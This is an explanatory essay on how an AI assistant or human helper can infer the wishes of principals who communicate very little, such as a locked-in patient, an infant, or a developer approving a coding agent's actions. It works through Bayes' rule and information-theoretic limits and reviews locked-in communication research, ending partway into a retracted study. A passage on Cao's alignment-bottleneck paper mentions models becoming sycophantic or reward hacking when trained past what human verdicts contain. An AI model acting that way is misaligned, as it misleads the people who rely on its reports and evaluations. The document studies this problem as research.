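# Aligning AI to principals who can communicate only a few bits

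## Three kinds of principal and the task they share

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf has to work out what that person wants. Usually the person can help by explaining the request, giving examples or objecting when the result is wrong. Some people can communicate much less. A person with near-complete paralysis may answer only yes or no, a twelve-month-old can say hardly any words, and someone who gives a hard technical job to a very capable AI may only be able to accept or refuse the result. In each case, the helper has to act on very little evidence of what the person wants. AI researchers and disability practitioners have each developed methods for doing this.

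### Three cases

*Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome* (Caligari, Giardini and Guenzi, 2022) describes a 51-year-old Italian woman under the pseudonym Lisa. A brain haemorrhage shortly after her daughter's birth left her with locked-in syndrome, near-complete paralysis with consciousness intact. A few weeks later she began answering closed questions by raising her left eyebrow. Within months she was composing whole sentences by twitching the eyebrow when a caregiver, reciting the alphabet, reached the letter she wanted. Fifteen years after the haemorrhage, she could deliberately move little more than that eyebrow and the tip of her left thumb.

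Lisa's wants are as varied as any adult's, but she can express them only through one small movement at a time. When the researchers gave her a device she could work with her thumb, she asked, unprompted, whether it could go faster. A caregiver working through a list of yes/no questions would probably never have reached that request. Her caregiver has to decide whether a twitch was intentional, which letter or question to offer next, and how far to guess ahead. Guessing saves effort, but it can influence what she says. Lisa wrote slightly more slowly with the device than with a caregiver, but she chose her words without suggestions.

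A one-year-old at a table points at a cup. Children start to point between 9 and 12 months, and Rohlfing, Grimminger and Lüke (2017), in *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*, list four motives for it. The child may want the cup, want to learn about it, want to share an interest in it, or be helping an adult who is looking for it. (In one experiment, infants pointed more at an object when the experimenter was searching for it and had not seen it fall.) The child can send only a direction, perhaps with a noise, and *When do toddlers point during mealtime?* notes that pointing has no specific meaning by itself. So the adult must choose whether to hand over the cup, name it, or admire it too. Adults use whatever comes with the gesture to decide. According to *Turn-taking*, by the time a child is eighteen months old, adults typically name the object if the child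 points silently, and are more likely to hand it over if the child also makes a sound.

The third person is a software developer who works with a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs on its own. The developer wants software that works and does no damage. The agent sometimes stops, and the developer clicks to approve or reject what it proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic suspects that many people click through the permission requests by reflex. The agent therefore has to decide how much weight to give an approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this habit approval fatigue, and reports that the major agent platforms are moving beyond simple approve-or-reject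 gates.

More buttons would not help a developer who cannot follow the work. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an AI learned to do a backflip from 900 human judgements of which of two attempts was better. A backflip is hard to specify but easy to recognise, so simple judgements can be enough. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that once an AI exceeds its supervisor, the human reviewer can no longer judge every change to the code. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it as correctly rewarding the intended behaviour even where humans cannot efficiently judge it. The emphasis has shifted over time from supervisors who lack time to supervisors who cannot follow the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues,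 about making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 one by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform us. The developer in the third case may well have both problems.

### Principals, signals and bits

An AI's *principal* is the person it acts for and whose goals it should serve. The word comes from economics, where a principal such as an employer sets incentives for an agent such as an employee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the human a robot serves. The paper notes that, unlike an employee, who has desires of their own, the robot in its model goes wrong only because it doesn't know what the principal wants. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses the word more broadly, to cover the company itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. Each of the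 three cases above has just one principal.

The *assistant* is whoever infers the principal's goal and acts on it, whether an AI or, in disability practice, a human partner. A *signal* is anything the principal does that the assistant reads as evidence of a goal, such as a blink, a gesture, a choice or a verdict. The principal doesn't have to intend it as a message. A three-month-old adjusts its posture when an adult comes to pick it up, and Rohlfing and colleagues count this as a gesture.

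A *bit* is the information in one error-free answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer the assistant could have predicted carries less. If every permission request had the same 97 per cent chance of approval, a click would carry about 0.2 bits on average. A verdict on a plan, with its 39 per cent chance of rejection, would carry nearly a full bit. These figures are upper limits because they assume the principal makes no errors.

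How much an assistant can learn from a few bits depends on what it believed beforehand. The probabilities it gives to the candidate goals before any signal arrives are called the *prior*, and its updated probabilities after a signal are called the *posterior*. To compute the posterior using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each goal's prior probability by the chance that a principal with that goal would have produced the signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

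Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caregiver wonders whether a woman who answers yes by raising an eyebrow wants a blanket. The room is a little cool, and the caregiver puts the chance that she does at 30 per cent. In earlier tests, her eyebrow went up 90 per cent of the time when she meant yes and, because of involuntary twitches, 10 per cent of the time when she meant no. The caregiver asks, and the eyebrow goes up.

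- She wants a blanket: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- She does not: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- Posterior probability that she wants one: 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

If the caregiver repeats the question and the eyebrow goes up again, the probability rises to about 97 per cent, assuming that a twitch the first time doesn't make a second twitch more likely. In a heatwave, the caregiver might have started from 5 per cent. The first raised eyebrow would then have raised the probability to only 32 per cent, and "no" would still have been more likely. The same movement from the same woman would therefore justify fetching the blanket on one day and asking again on another.

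The rule applies to the other two principals as well. When a child makes a noise while pointing, "give me that" becomes more probable, because children who want the object are more likely to make a noise. If the developer would approve flawed work just as readily as sound work, the assistant learns nothing from the approving click about whether the work is sound. It multiplies the probabilities of both possibilities by the same number, so after rescaling the posterior equals the prior.

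### Where the methods come from

Assistance games come from research on AI alignment. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues were responding to inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches someone act and infers the goal that would make those actions the best ones. They saw two problems with using it for alignment. A robot that simply adopts the goal it infers may watch someone make coffee and end up wanting coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, teaches the robot less than one who stops to show it where the spare coffee is. They proposed a game in which both players share the human's reward but only the human knows what it is, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. The model assumes that the principal knows from the start what they want, that their wants stay fixed, and that they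 share the robot's prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes a human who knows the objective and a prior known to both sides. Lisa fits that description fairly well, but a one-year-old may not have settled what the pointing is for, and the developer may know the goal perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a piece of work meets it.

Clarification policies are rules for deciding whether to ask the principal something, and what to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea of weighing what a question is worth to Howard's value-of-information theory of 1966. Designers of interfaces and search engines worked on it before the present generation of AI agents, as the references in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) show. An agent that guesses instead of asking can waste work. In an example from *Ask Early,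 Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent spends thirty actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that language models only told to ask when in doubt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

This second tradition overlaps with the first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases its policy on an assistance game and specifies that the user always speaks first, with a request. The user then answers any question the assistant asks and, in some versions, can correct the assistant after it has acted. In the experiments, a language model plays this user. Lisa can answer questions, but each answer takes her effort and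 she depends on someone else to offer the options. A one-year-old can start the exchange by pointing and can protest at the result, but can hardly answer a question about what the pointing meant.

Disability practice is older and less formal, and its assistants have mostly been people. Its clinical side is augmentative and alternative communication, or AAC. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's guide, *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, defines it as an area of practice that supplements or compensates for impaired speech and language. Its methods range from gestures and letter boards to devices that speak. Practitioners start from the abilities the person already has, as *Assessing Communication in Children with Complex Communication Needs* stresses. Lisa's caregiver was using a standard method called partner-assisted scanning, in which the partner goes through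 the items one by one and the person signals at the right one. Clinicians also check that the signal works. For locked-in patients, *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) places checks of the patient's level of consciousness and the reliability of the yes/no response early, before more elaborate methods. The patient and partner also have to agree on a code, such as one blink for no and two for yes, or holding the eyes in one position for yes.

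The legal side of the practice is supported decision-making. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) tells states to stop appointing substitutes who decide according to a disabled person's supposed best interests, and instead to support the person in deciding, which can include recognising unconventional methods of communication. Where serious efforts still leave an adult's wishes unclear, the assistant must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The Committee explained this standard in little detail. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, objects to reading "best" as simply "most accurate". Disability practitioners assume there is a person whose will counts but doubt that the channel works, whereas the AI researchers assume a working channel and worry about what the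 message means.

### The steps of the task

Put together, the three traditions suggest a sequence.

1. Test the signal. The assistant finds out whether the principal does anything that depends reliably on what they want.
2. Choose the starting assumptions: which goals are candidates at all, and how probable each one is.
3. Read the signal, which includes judging whether the principal was trying to inform anyone.
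4. Ask, if the answer is worth what it costs the principal to give.
5. Act on the posterior, or hold back, while some doubt remains.
6. Check whose wish the assistant has carried out. A caregiver who finishes Lisa's sentences may be writing them.

An assistant will repeat these steps many times, and may have to return to the first if something surprises it at the last. Assistance games have most to offer on the second and third steps, and clarification policies on the fourth and fifth. Disability practice has the longest experience with the first and last steps, which the two AI traditions mostly skip because they assume a principal who has a working signal and speaks for themselves.

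Treating the three principals together is a proposal, which the following sections test. A partial precedent comes from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Fortune (2025) as saying that a baby's control over its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But Hinton is concerned with making an AI care about people, and a mother who cares about her baby still has to work out why it is crying.

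One reason for doubt is that the three principals have different limits. Lisa struggles to communicate the judgements she can form. The developer can say anything but has trouble forming a judgement in the first place. The child has trouble with both, and the child's wants are still taking shape. Being able to send more bits would help Lisa at once but might do nothing for the developer.

The cases also differ in who is entitled to decide. The sources take similar positions on the two adults. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that a person's legal right to decide does not depend on their decision-making skills. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that an agent can foresee the consequences of a decision about software better than any engineer without being entitled to make it. Neither principle applies easily to the child. The Committee rejects the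 best-interests standard for adults only, and a parent who correctly understands that a one-year-old is pointing at a knife because they want it is still right to withhold it.

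## How much a few bits can settle

Suppose a woman with locked-in syndrome wants one of 1,000 things, and she can answer three yes/no questions without error before she tires. Her three answers can form only eight combinations, such as yes-yes-no. Her caregiver will settle on one guess for each combination, which makes at most eight different guesses. If she wants one of the other things, of which there are at least 992, the caregiver will guess wrong.

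### The counting limit

More generally, after k error-free yes/no answers, an assistant can arrive at no more than 2^k different guesses, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. Its chance of being right is therefore at most the total prior probability of the 2^k most likely goals. It can reach this limit by listing those goals and halving the list with each question. With eight goals, it would ask whether the right one is among the first four, then narrow four to two, and then two to one.

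If the caregiver thinks all 1,000 things are equally likely, any eight of them hold 0.8 per cent of the prior, so three yes-or-no answers give at best a 0.8 per cent chance of success. That chance can rise to 90 per cent if the caregiver knows the woman well enough to put 90 per cent of the prior on eight things.

In both cases the answers multiply the chance of success by eight, so the difference between the cases comes from the prior. A caregiver guessing without asking anything would be right 0.1 per cent of the time with the equal prior, and about 11 per cent of the time with the informed one if the eight favourites are equally likely. An equal prior over 1,000 goals leaves almost 10 bits of uncertainty, while the informed prior leaves about 4.2 if the other 992 goals share the remaining 10 per cent equally. Knowing the woman therefore removes nearly six bits of uncertainty, about twice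 as many as her three answers supply.

An assistant needs at least log₂ N bits to be certain of picking the right goal from N candidates, which means ten error-free yes-or-no answers for 1,000 goals and twenty for a million. With a good prior, the average is much lower. The informed caregiver could first ask whether the woman wants one of her eight favourites. Nine times out of ten she would say yes, and three more questions would identify which one. Otherwise the caregiver would need up to ten more, so the average is under five questions.

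With this shortcut, the woman has to answer eleven questions instead of four when she wants something unusual. If she has the strength for only three, the caregiver uses them all to divide up the favourites, she answers no each time, and the caregiver brings her the eighth thing on the list instead of what she wanted. This will happen often if the caregiver has misjudged her habits.

The limit applies to a single decision with time for only a few answers. Over an afternoon, a person with one working movement can communicate much more. Lisa, the Italian woman who spells with her eyebrow, listens to a caregiver recite the alphabet. Each letter is a yes/no question, and keeping still means no. Picking one of the 21 letters of the Italian alphabet takes at least 4.4 bits if all are equally likely. Reciting them in order takes eleven questions on average, because most answers are a predictable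 no. This is slow, but a dozen letters can distinguish more messages than a caregiver could list.

### Answers that may be wrong

Real signals contain errors. A blink may be a reflex, and a tired person may miss the moment to respond. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed how to calculate the most information that a noisy signal can carry, its channel capacity. If a yes/no answer is wrong with probability e, whichever answer the person meant and whatever happened on earlier questions, its capacity in bits is

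1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

H(e) measures the assistant's uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong, and it is large even when errors are rare. In the blanket example, the answers given by raised eyebrow were right 90 per cent of the time, but each carried at most 0.53 bits because the caregiver could not tell which answers were wrong.

Dividing log₂ 1,000 by the capacity gives the minimum number of answers needed to reliably identify one goal among 1,000. The table compares several levels of reliability, including 86.6 and 70 per cent, which come from the work on testing signals in the next section. The last column gives the chance that all ten answers are correct when an assistant asks ten questions once each.

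| Answers that are correct | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed, at least | Chance that ten in a row are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.71 | about 14 | 60% |
| 86.6% | 0.43 | about 23 | 24% |
| 70% | 0.12 | about 84 | 3% |

At one answer every ten seconds, 84 answers take fourteen minutes. In practice an assistant will need more answers than the minimum. If answers are 86.6 per cent reliable, asking each of the ten questions five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of getting all ten right from 24 to 82 per cent, but takes fifty questions. An assistant that updates its probabilities after every answer and repeats only the questions still in doubt can come closer to the minimum, which is 23 at that reliability.

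A good prior saves more answers when the answers are less reliable. Choosing among the eight options it favours takes three bits, which requires at least about seven answers at 86.6 per cent reliability, or 25 at 70 per cent. Without the prior, the minimum at 70 per cent is about 84.

Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. If the woman has misheard the question or fallen asleep, asking again may produce the same wrong answer. The same can happen when a person hears the question correctly and gives the answer they intend, but is mistaken.

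### From wants to judgement to signal

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models mistaken judgements separately from badly transmitted ones. What a person truly wants shapes their judgement, which shapes the signal they send. The assistant sees the signal and the context, but not the judgement. Cognitive capacity is the most information about what the person wants that can get into the judgement, and articulation capacity is the most information about the judgement that can get into the signal. The information about what the person wants that reaches the assistant can't exceed the smaller of the two, because processing a message can't add information about its source.

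The amount that gets through may well be less than the smaller one. Cao notes that the two stages need not fit together. A developer reviewing code may form one opinion about whether it is correct and another about whether it is tidy. If a quick approval mostly reflects tidiness, the useful opinion about correctness doesn't get through, even though the click had room for it.

Cao then uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects information with error, to show how often an assistant must fail. In the simplest case, one of M equally likely goals is the right one and every wrong guess is equally bad. If the total capacity is C bits, then

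error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

(In the general version, Cao multiplies the right-hand side by the smallest loss from a wrong choice, so that near misses can count for less.) With three bits and 1,000 goals, the formula gives an error rate of at least 60 per cent. The counting limit shows that the lowest error rate achievable with three error-free answers is exactly 99.2 per cent. Cao's bound is correct, but an assistant's designer who took it as a forecast would expect 40 successes in 100 tries and get fewer than one on average.

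The gap arises because the formula depends only on the number of bits, whatever form they take. A signal that can name any of the 1,000 goals might name the right one 40 per cent of the time and otherwise name a wrong one at random. This signal carries about three bits, and an assistant that follows it has an error rate of 60 per cent, as the formula allows. Three yes/no answers also carry three bits, but they have only eight possible outcomes. An assistant that has to commit to a single guess may therefore serve two principals very differently even if they send the same amount of information.

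Cao concludes that collecting more labels (human verdicts used to train an AI) cannot by itself bring the error rate below the bound. This is true in Cao's model, where every label concerns a new target. The AI can learn from more labels how to interpret a verdict, but the next verdict will contain no more information than before. The conclusion does not extend to a caregiver who asks twice about the same blanket, because two answers about the same wish can give more information than one. But if all the answers express the same judgement, together they cannot give the caregiver more information than that judgement contains.

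In Cao's terms, Lisa is limited by articulation capacity, the developer by cognitive capacity and the one-year-old by both. The model assumes that a person has a settled want, though, which the child may not have yet. Repeating questions, improving the device or giving her more time would all help Lisa convey more of her judgement. Asking the developer for five verdicts on the same evidence would mostly repeat the same mistake. To help the developer, the assistant has to improve the developer's judgement, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

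Low cognitive capacity creates a further danger when developers train an AI on people's verdicts. Cao argues that once the AI has learned everything the verdicts contain about what people want, further training tends to fit the quirks of the verdicts instead. Cao finds this consistent with reports of sycophancy, where a model tells people what they like to hear, and of reward hacking, where it earns a high score without doing the task properly. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves measuring these capacities in real settings to future work, and nobody can yet put a number on the developer's cognitive capacity as an engineer can on the reliability of a blink.

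### Agreeing on many things at once

An assistant that acts for someone over months has to get many things right, which is harder than picking one goal from a list. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different priors. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible method needs on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

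*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the full proof, which is closely related to the counting limit. With t bits, the agents can exchange at most 2^t different messages, and there must be enough of these to bring both sides within the tolerance. This requires about log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits for each pair of agents and each objective. For one person and one AI who must come within 0.01 of each other with 90 per cent probability, that is about 5.5 bits per objective, or 550 bits for a hundred objectives. A developer could type 550 bits, or about seventy characters, in under a minute. Getting them all from someone whose yes/no answers are 70 per cent reliable would take more than 4,600 answers.

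Nayebi's theorem shows that some objectives and priors require this much communication even between agents who reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and never lose a message. The argument is that real people and machines would need even more. But the theorem concerns the hardest problems, and typical objectives and priors may require less. The count also combines messages in both directions, although a principal who hears normally but answers with one eyebrow can receive bits much more easily than send them. And it counts equally as agreement whether the assistant learns the principal's view or the principal comes round to the assistant's.

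Nayebi concludes that developers should not try to encode all human values, and recommends compressing the list of objectives, delegating some of them or revealing them gradually. This approach suits a principal who can communicate only a few bits. For example, a caregiver can find out whether Lisa is cold without learning her views on everything else.

The bound also grows as the agents' priors get further apart. Nayebi analyses methods in which the agents first construct a shared prior and each bit changes the relative likelihoods by at most a fixed factor. Under some further conditions, these methods need on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the number of states and ν is the distance between the agents' priors. With 1,000 states, a distance of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, Dν is 500 and log₂(1/ε) is less than 7. If the priors match, ν is zero and the Dν term disappears.

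One objection is that pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, may already supply nearly all the necessary bits. The model learns from trillions of words of human writing, and if most of what people value can be worked out from that text, a person need only point the model towards the right part of what it has learned. Nayebi accepts that training on human data may bring priors close together, but replies that a pointer does not avoid the bound. A short pointer works only if something has already narrowed down the possibilities, and that narrowing takes just as many bits whether it happens before or after the person speaks.

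The reply is correct about the total number of bits. But for a principal who can send only a few, the number they have to send themselves is what matters. Other people wrote the training text, so the woman with the eyebrow doesn't have to send the information in it. She may have to send only a handful of bits, even if the total is as large as Nayebi calculates.

Recent evidence suggests that a model's earlier training can supply most of what it needs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for correct answers. They assigned the rewards at random, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct. In one test they also replaced the questions with random fragments of text, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem. A model that started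 at 20.5 per cent accuracy on real problems reached 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, its accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

The effect depended on what the model had learned beforehand. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on identical responses with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other had a little further training on higher-quality and more task-focused text. In one comparison, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent.

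The averages are much less striking than the best runs, and picking the best of 32 runs takes a person or a test that can recognise correct answers. That choice can itself supply up to five bits. Mathematics is also an easy case for the objection, because the right answer is the same for everyone. A model can learn from pretraining that people in a cool room often want blankets, but it could hardly have learned that Lisa would want her writing device to go faster. A wish with a prior probability of one in a million takes about twenty bits to establish, however much text the model has read, so people with unusual wishes gain least from pretraining.

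### What bits leave out

Some people who live with locked-in syndrome object to measuring communication this way at all. For *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?* (2026), van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues interviewed eight people who had or used to have the condition, eight partners and children of people with it, and ten healthcare professionals, most of them Dutch. They wanted to know what developers of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands, should aim for. Developers usually report speed, accuracy or information transfer rate (bits per unit of time).

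The researchers interviewed locked-in people by exchanging encrypted documents with no time limit, and each interview took between 23 and 79 days. The other interviews took place in person or by video call, and none lasted much over an hour and a half. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Every locked-in participant either could move more than their eyes or had recovered, so the study's evidence on total paralysis comes from others, including three relatives of people who could no longer communicate at all.

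All eight locked-in participants said people talk about them instead of to them. One said that without communication "you might as well be a statue in the corner". Seven of the eight relatives described conversation shrinking to practical matters, and one listed what was left: cold, warm, drink, pain. Tone was another common problem. A woman who speaks through a computer said her husband always thinks she is angry and her children think she is yelling. Van Balen and colleagues conclude from such accounts that communication also sustains what they call relational personhood, the extent to which people see and treat each other as full persons. They propose a questionnaire to measure it.

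Information theory doesn't measure everything that matters in a message. The woman whose tone her family misreads has a sign for "I love you", which she and her husband make by each forming an O with their mouths. He presumably knows already that she loves him, so the sign carries almost no information, but neither of them would want an assistant to leave it out. An assistant that maximized the bits from each of her movements would drop the greetings, the thanks and the jokes, and keep the questions about pain.

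The limits in this section still hold despite the objection, because they concern a narrower task. Three yes/no answers can't pick out more than eight goals, whatever else passes between two people. The interviews also give reasons to care about the quantities engineers measure. All the locked-in participants and all the relatives said that slowness harms a conversation. Some locked-in people described groups moving on before they could finish, and one said he missed quick repartee most. Van Balen and colleagues themselves expect faster devices to help people take part in conversations and so support relational personhood.

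Reliability also affects a caregiver's trust. One daughter described how her mother called for attention through a brain-computer interface. The mother wanted it to respond quickly, while the daughter wanted it to be accurate. As false alarms increased, the daughter no longer went to her mother every time it signaled. A designer could use the capacity formula to compare a fast, unreliable setting with a slow, reliable one, but the formula doesn't account for the risk that a caregiver who has lost trust in the alarm may ignore a real call.

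The interviews also show that the number of bits a movement carries depends on the partner as well as the person making it. The woman with the sign for love also stares cross-eyed at her nose when she wants it cleaned, and lets her tongue hang out when she is hot. Another man ordered two kinds of sausage with two different finger movements. A stranger would learn little from any of these. Van Balen and colleagues therefore advise clinicians not to dismiss a relative's claim to understand someone just because they can't see the signal themselves.

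The daughter's mother eventually lost all ability to communicate. The daughter told the interviewer that she now sometimes fills in what her mother wants or needs, "as if I create some kind of fake relationship". Her mother's signals carry zero bits, so the daughter can act only on her prior. After years of living with her mother, that prior may be very good, and the care it leads to may often be what her mother wants. Still, the daughter said it had become harder to see her mother as a person.

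## Finding a signal and testing its reliability

Doctors can take months, and in rare cases years, to recognise that a patient has locked-in syndrome, according to *Advancing the detection of hidden awareness following severe brain injury*. During that time the patient may be able to answer questions, but nobody has found a movement they can answer with. An assistant therefore has to look for something the person can do on purpose, and then measure how often it interprets that signal correctly.

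### Looking for a movement

A clinician gives simple commands such as "squeeze my hand" and watches for a response. If the patient also makes the movement without being asked, it may be a reflex. The movement can be very small. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* used software to find facial movements in patients who seemed not to respond.

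A machine may not detect a movement that a human partner can see. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* (Käthner, Kübler and Halder, 2015) describes a 55-year-old Norwegian man who had been locked in for six years. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He spelled by looking at a group of letters on a cardboard frame and twitching his left eyebrow when a caregiver read out the right letter. His family could see the twitch, but an electrode above the eyebrow could not pick it up. The researchers asked him for another movement that he could control without tiring. He chose to look left and back, and later that day changed to looking right.

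He also tried an eye tracker and a brain-computer interface that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. He answered with the EEG system by silently counting one of two tones, and one choice could take 52 seconds. He could control all three devices. He said the EEG system was the easiest because it needed no precise eye movements, but also the most tiring. He decided to keep his letter board and said he would consider the EEG system if he lost control of his eyes.

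The person and the assistant then agree on a code. The simplest code counts a movement as yes and stillness as no, but if the person falls asleep, the assistant will read their stillness as no to every question. A code with a separate action for each answer avoids this, because the assistant can treat stillness as no answer. But it demands more of the person, who may have only one movement left.

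### Questions with known answers

To test the code, the assistant asks questions whose answers it already knows. Half the correct answers should be yes and half no, in random order. If most were yes, a muscle that twitched constantly would score well, and so would a young child who says yes to everything. Whoever watches for the signal should preferably not know the correct answer, because people tend to see the response they expect.

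Suppose the person gets 16 out of 20 right. Someone guessing can produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and 6,196 of these have at least 16 right. The chance of doing at least this well by guessing is therefore about 0.6 per cent.

A pass makes guessing an unlikely explanation, but it gives only a rough idea of how reliable the person's answers are. A score of 18 out of 20, for example, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true reliability of about 68 to 99 per cent. The assistant also needs to know how often the signal appears when the person means yes and how often when they mean no. The caregiver in the blanket example needed both figures to apply Bayes' rule. The designer of an assistance game usually specifies how a person with a given goal will behave, but with a new patient somebody has to measure it.

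Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024) describes an EEG system for answering yes-or-no questions. People heard "yes" repeated in one ear and "no" in the other, and answered by paying attention to one of them, which the system tried to detect. Of 18 healthy volunteers, 17 scored above chance, and the average score for the group was 86 per cent. Two of seven severely disabled patients got 30 out of 30, which would happen by guessing about once in a billion tries. The other five could not control the system. All seven could communicate in some other way, so the researchers knew that the five were conscious and could check that they understood the task. If the five had lost their remaining movements before the test, the same result might have looked like evidence that they were unconscious.

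There is good reason to introduce a new signal while the old one still works. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a patient who first used a brain implant alongside an eye tracker. As the disease progressed, the eye tracker became unusable and the implant became the patient's only means of communication.

A signal that works one day may fail the next. Séguin and colleagues cite the case of a man with ALS who began training with a brain-computer interface three months before he became completely locked in, with no voluntary movement left. Over 27 months, his accuracy was below chance in 13 of 40 sessions. A caregiver may need a short test before every important conversation, and a second method for days when the person is tired.

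### Spelling without any movement

The best evidence of communication in complete locked-in syndrome comes from a German man with ALS. He used an eye tracker for a year, until he could no longer fix his gaze, and then his family read his eye movements without it. When they could no longer see the movements reliably, electrodes around his eyes detected them until February 2019. He had expected to lose this signal too, and had asked for an alternative while he could still communicate. Surgeons implanted two 64-electrode grids in his brain in March 2019.

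*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the patient's eye movements still differed between yes and no after he could no longer use them to communicate. The difference showed up only over tens of trials and changed between sessions. A signal can therefore show a statistically significant difference between yes and no and still be useless for asking whether someone is in pain.

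For almost three months after the operation, the implant didn't help either. The researchers asked the man to imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, but found no consistent response in his brain. On day 86 they tried neurofeedback. A computer turned the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone, and he tried to raise or lower the tone any way he could. He first matched a target tone on day 98, and began choosing letters on day 106. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he answered yes by holding the tone high or no by holding it low. If he did neither, the system recorded no answer.

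Each day, the researchers chose which neurons to use and then had the participant practise matching ten high and ten low target tones, played in mixed order. They usually went on to spelling if he matched at least 16 of the 20. They repeated this known-answer test daily because his neurons' firing rates changed even within a day.

In the practice blocks just before spelling, he got 4,936 of 5,700 trials right, or 86.6 per cent. This probably overstates how reliable he was in general, because the researchers usually let him spell only after a good block. But luck can't explain the result. Guessing would have produced about seven scores of 16 or more in the 1,176 practice blocks he did over the whole period, and he had over 200.

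Spelling was less consistent. The researchers held sessions on 135 days, but did not try spelling on the 28 days when he failed the practice test. He produced intelligible text on 44 of the other 107 days. A better practice score only weakly predicted better spelling, with a rank correlation of 0.28 (1 would be perfect agreement). The test could therefore show that he had some control that day, but not that he could keep it up long enough to write a sentence.

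Chaudhary and colleagues give his average speed as 1.08 characters a minute, or 5.2 bits a minute, but they count only the intelligible sessions. On the 44 successful days he spelled for about two hours a day. If he spent as long on each of the 63 unsuccessful days, his speed over all 107 days was about 0.44 intelligible characters a minute, less than half the published figure. A family deciding whether to have the operation would want to know this lower speed, and that he produced nothing readable on 63 of the 107 days.

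Three of the researchers decided which text was intelligible. They accepted misspelled or incomplete words if the family or an experimenter agreed on the meaning, so they may have read what they hoped to see into some of the text. Even so, the longer messages seem very unlikely to be noise. Someone choosing at random among the 30 options would spell a particular five-letter word about once in 24 million tries. The man spelled his own name, his son's and his wife's when the researchers asked him to. Later he asked to hear an album by the band Tool, played loud, invited his son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*, listed the soups he wanted through his feeding tube, and told the researchers to turn on word recognition.

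### The retracted study

Two members of that research team, Niels Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary, had already reported with colleagues in 2017 that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes/no questions with about 70 per cent accuracy. The researchers measured blood oxygen in the patients' brains by shining near-infrared light through the skull.

Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen, where Birbaumer was a senior professor, reanalysed the published data and found no difference between yes and no. The original analysis had averaged each measurement channel over all trials and sessions, and then compared the channels. This hid how much the responses varied from one session to the next. It also treated 20 channels as independent evidence, although they rose and fell together. Spüler randomly shuffled the yes and no labels ten times, which should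 have removed any real difference, and the original method still found a significant one every time. When Spüler trained a program to tell yes from no, it was right 49.4 per cent of the time. (The original paper left out some details of its own program, so this was not an exact repetition.)

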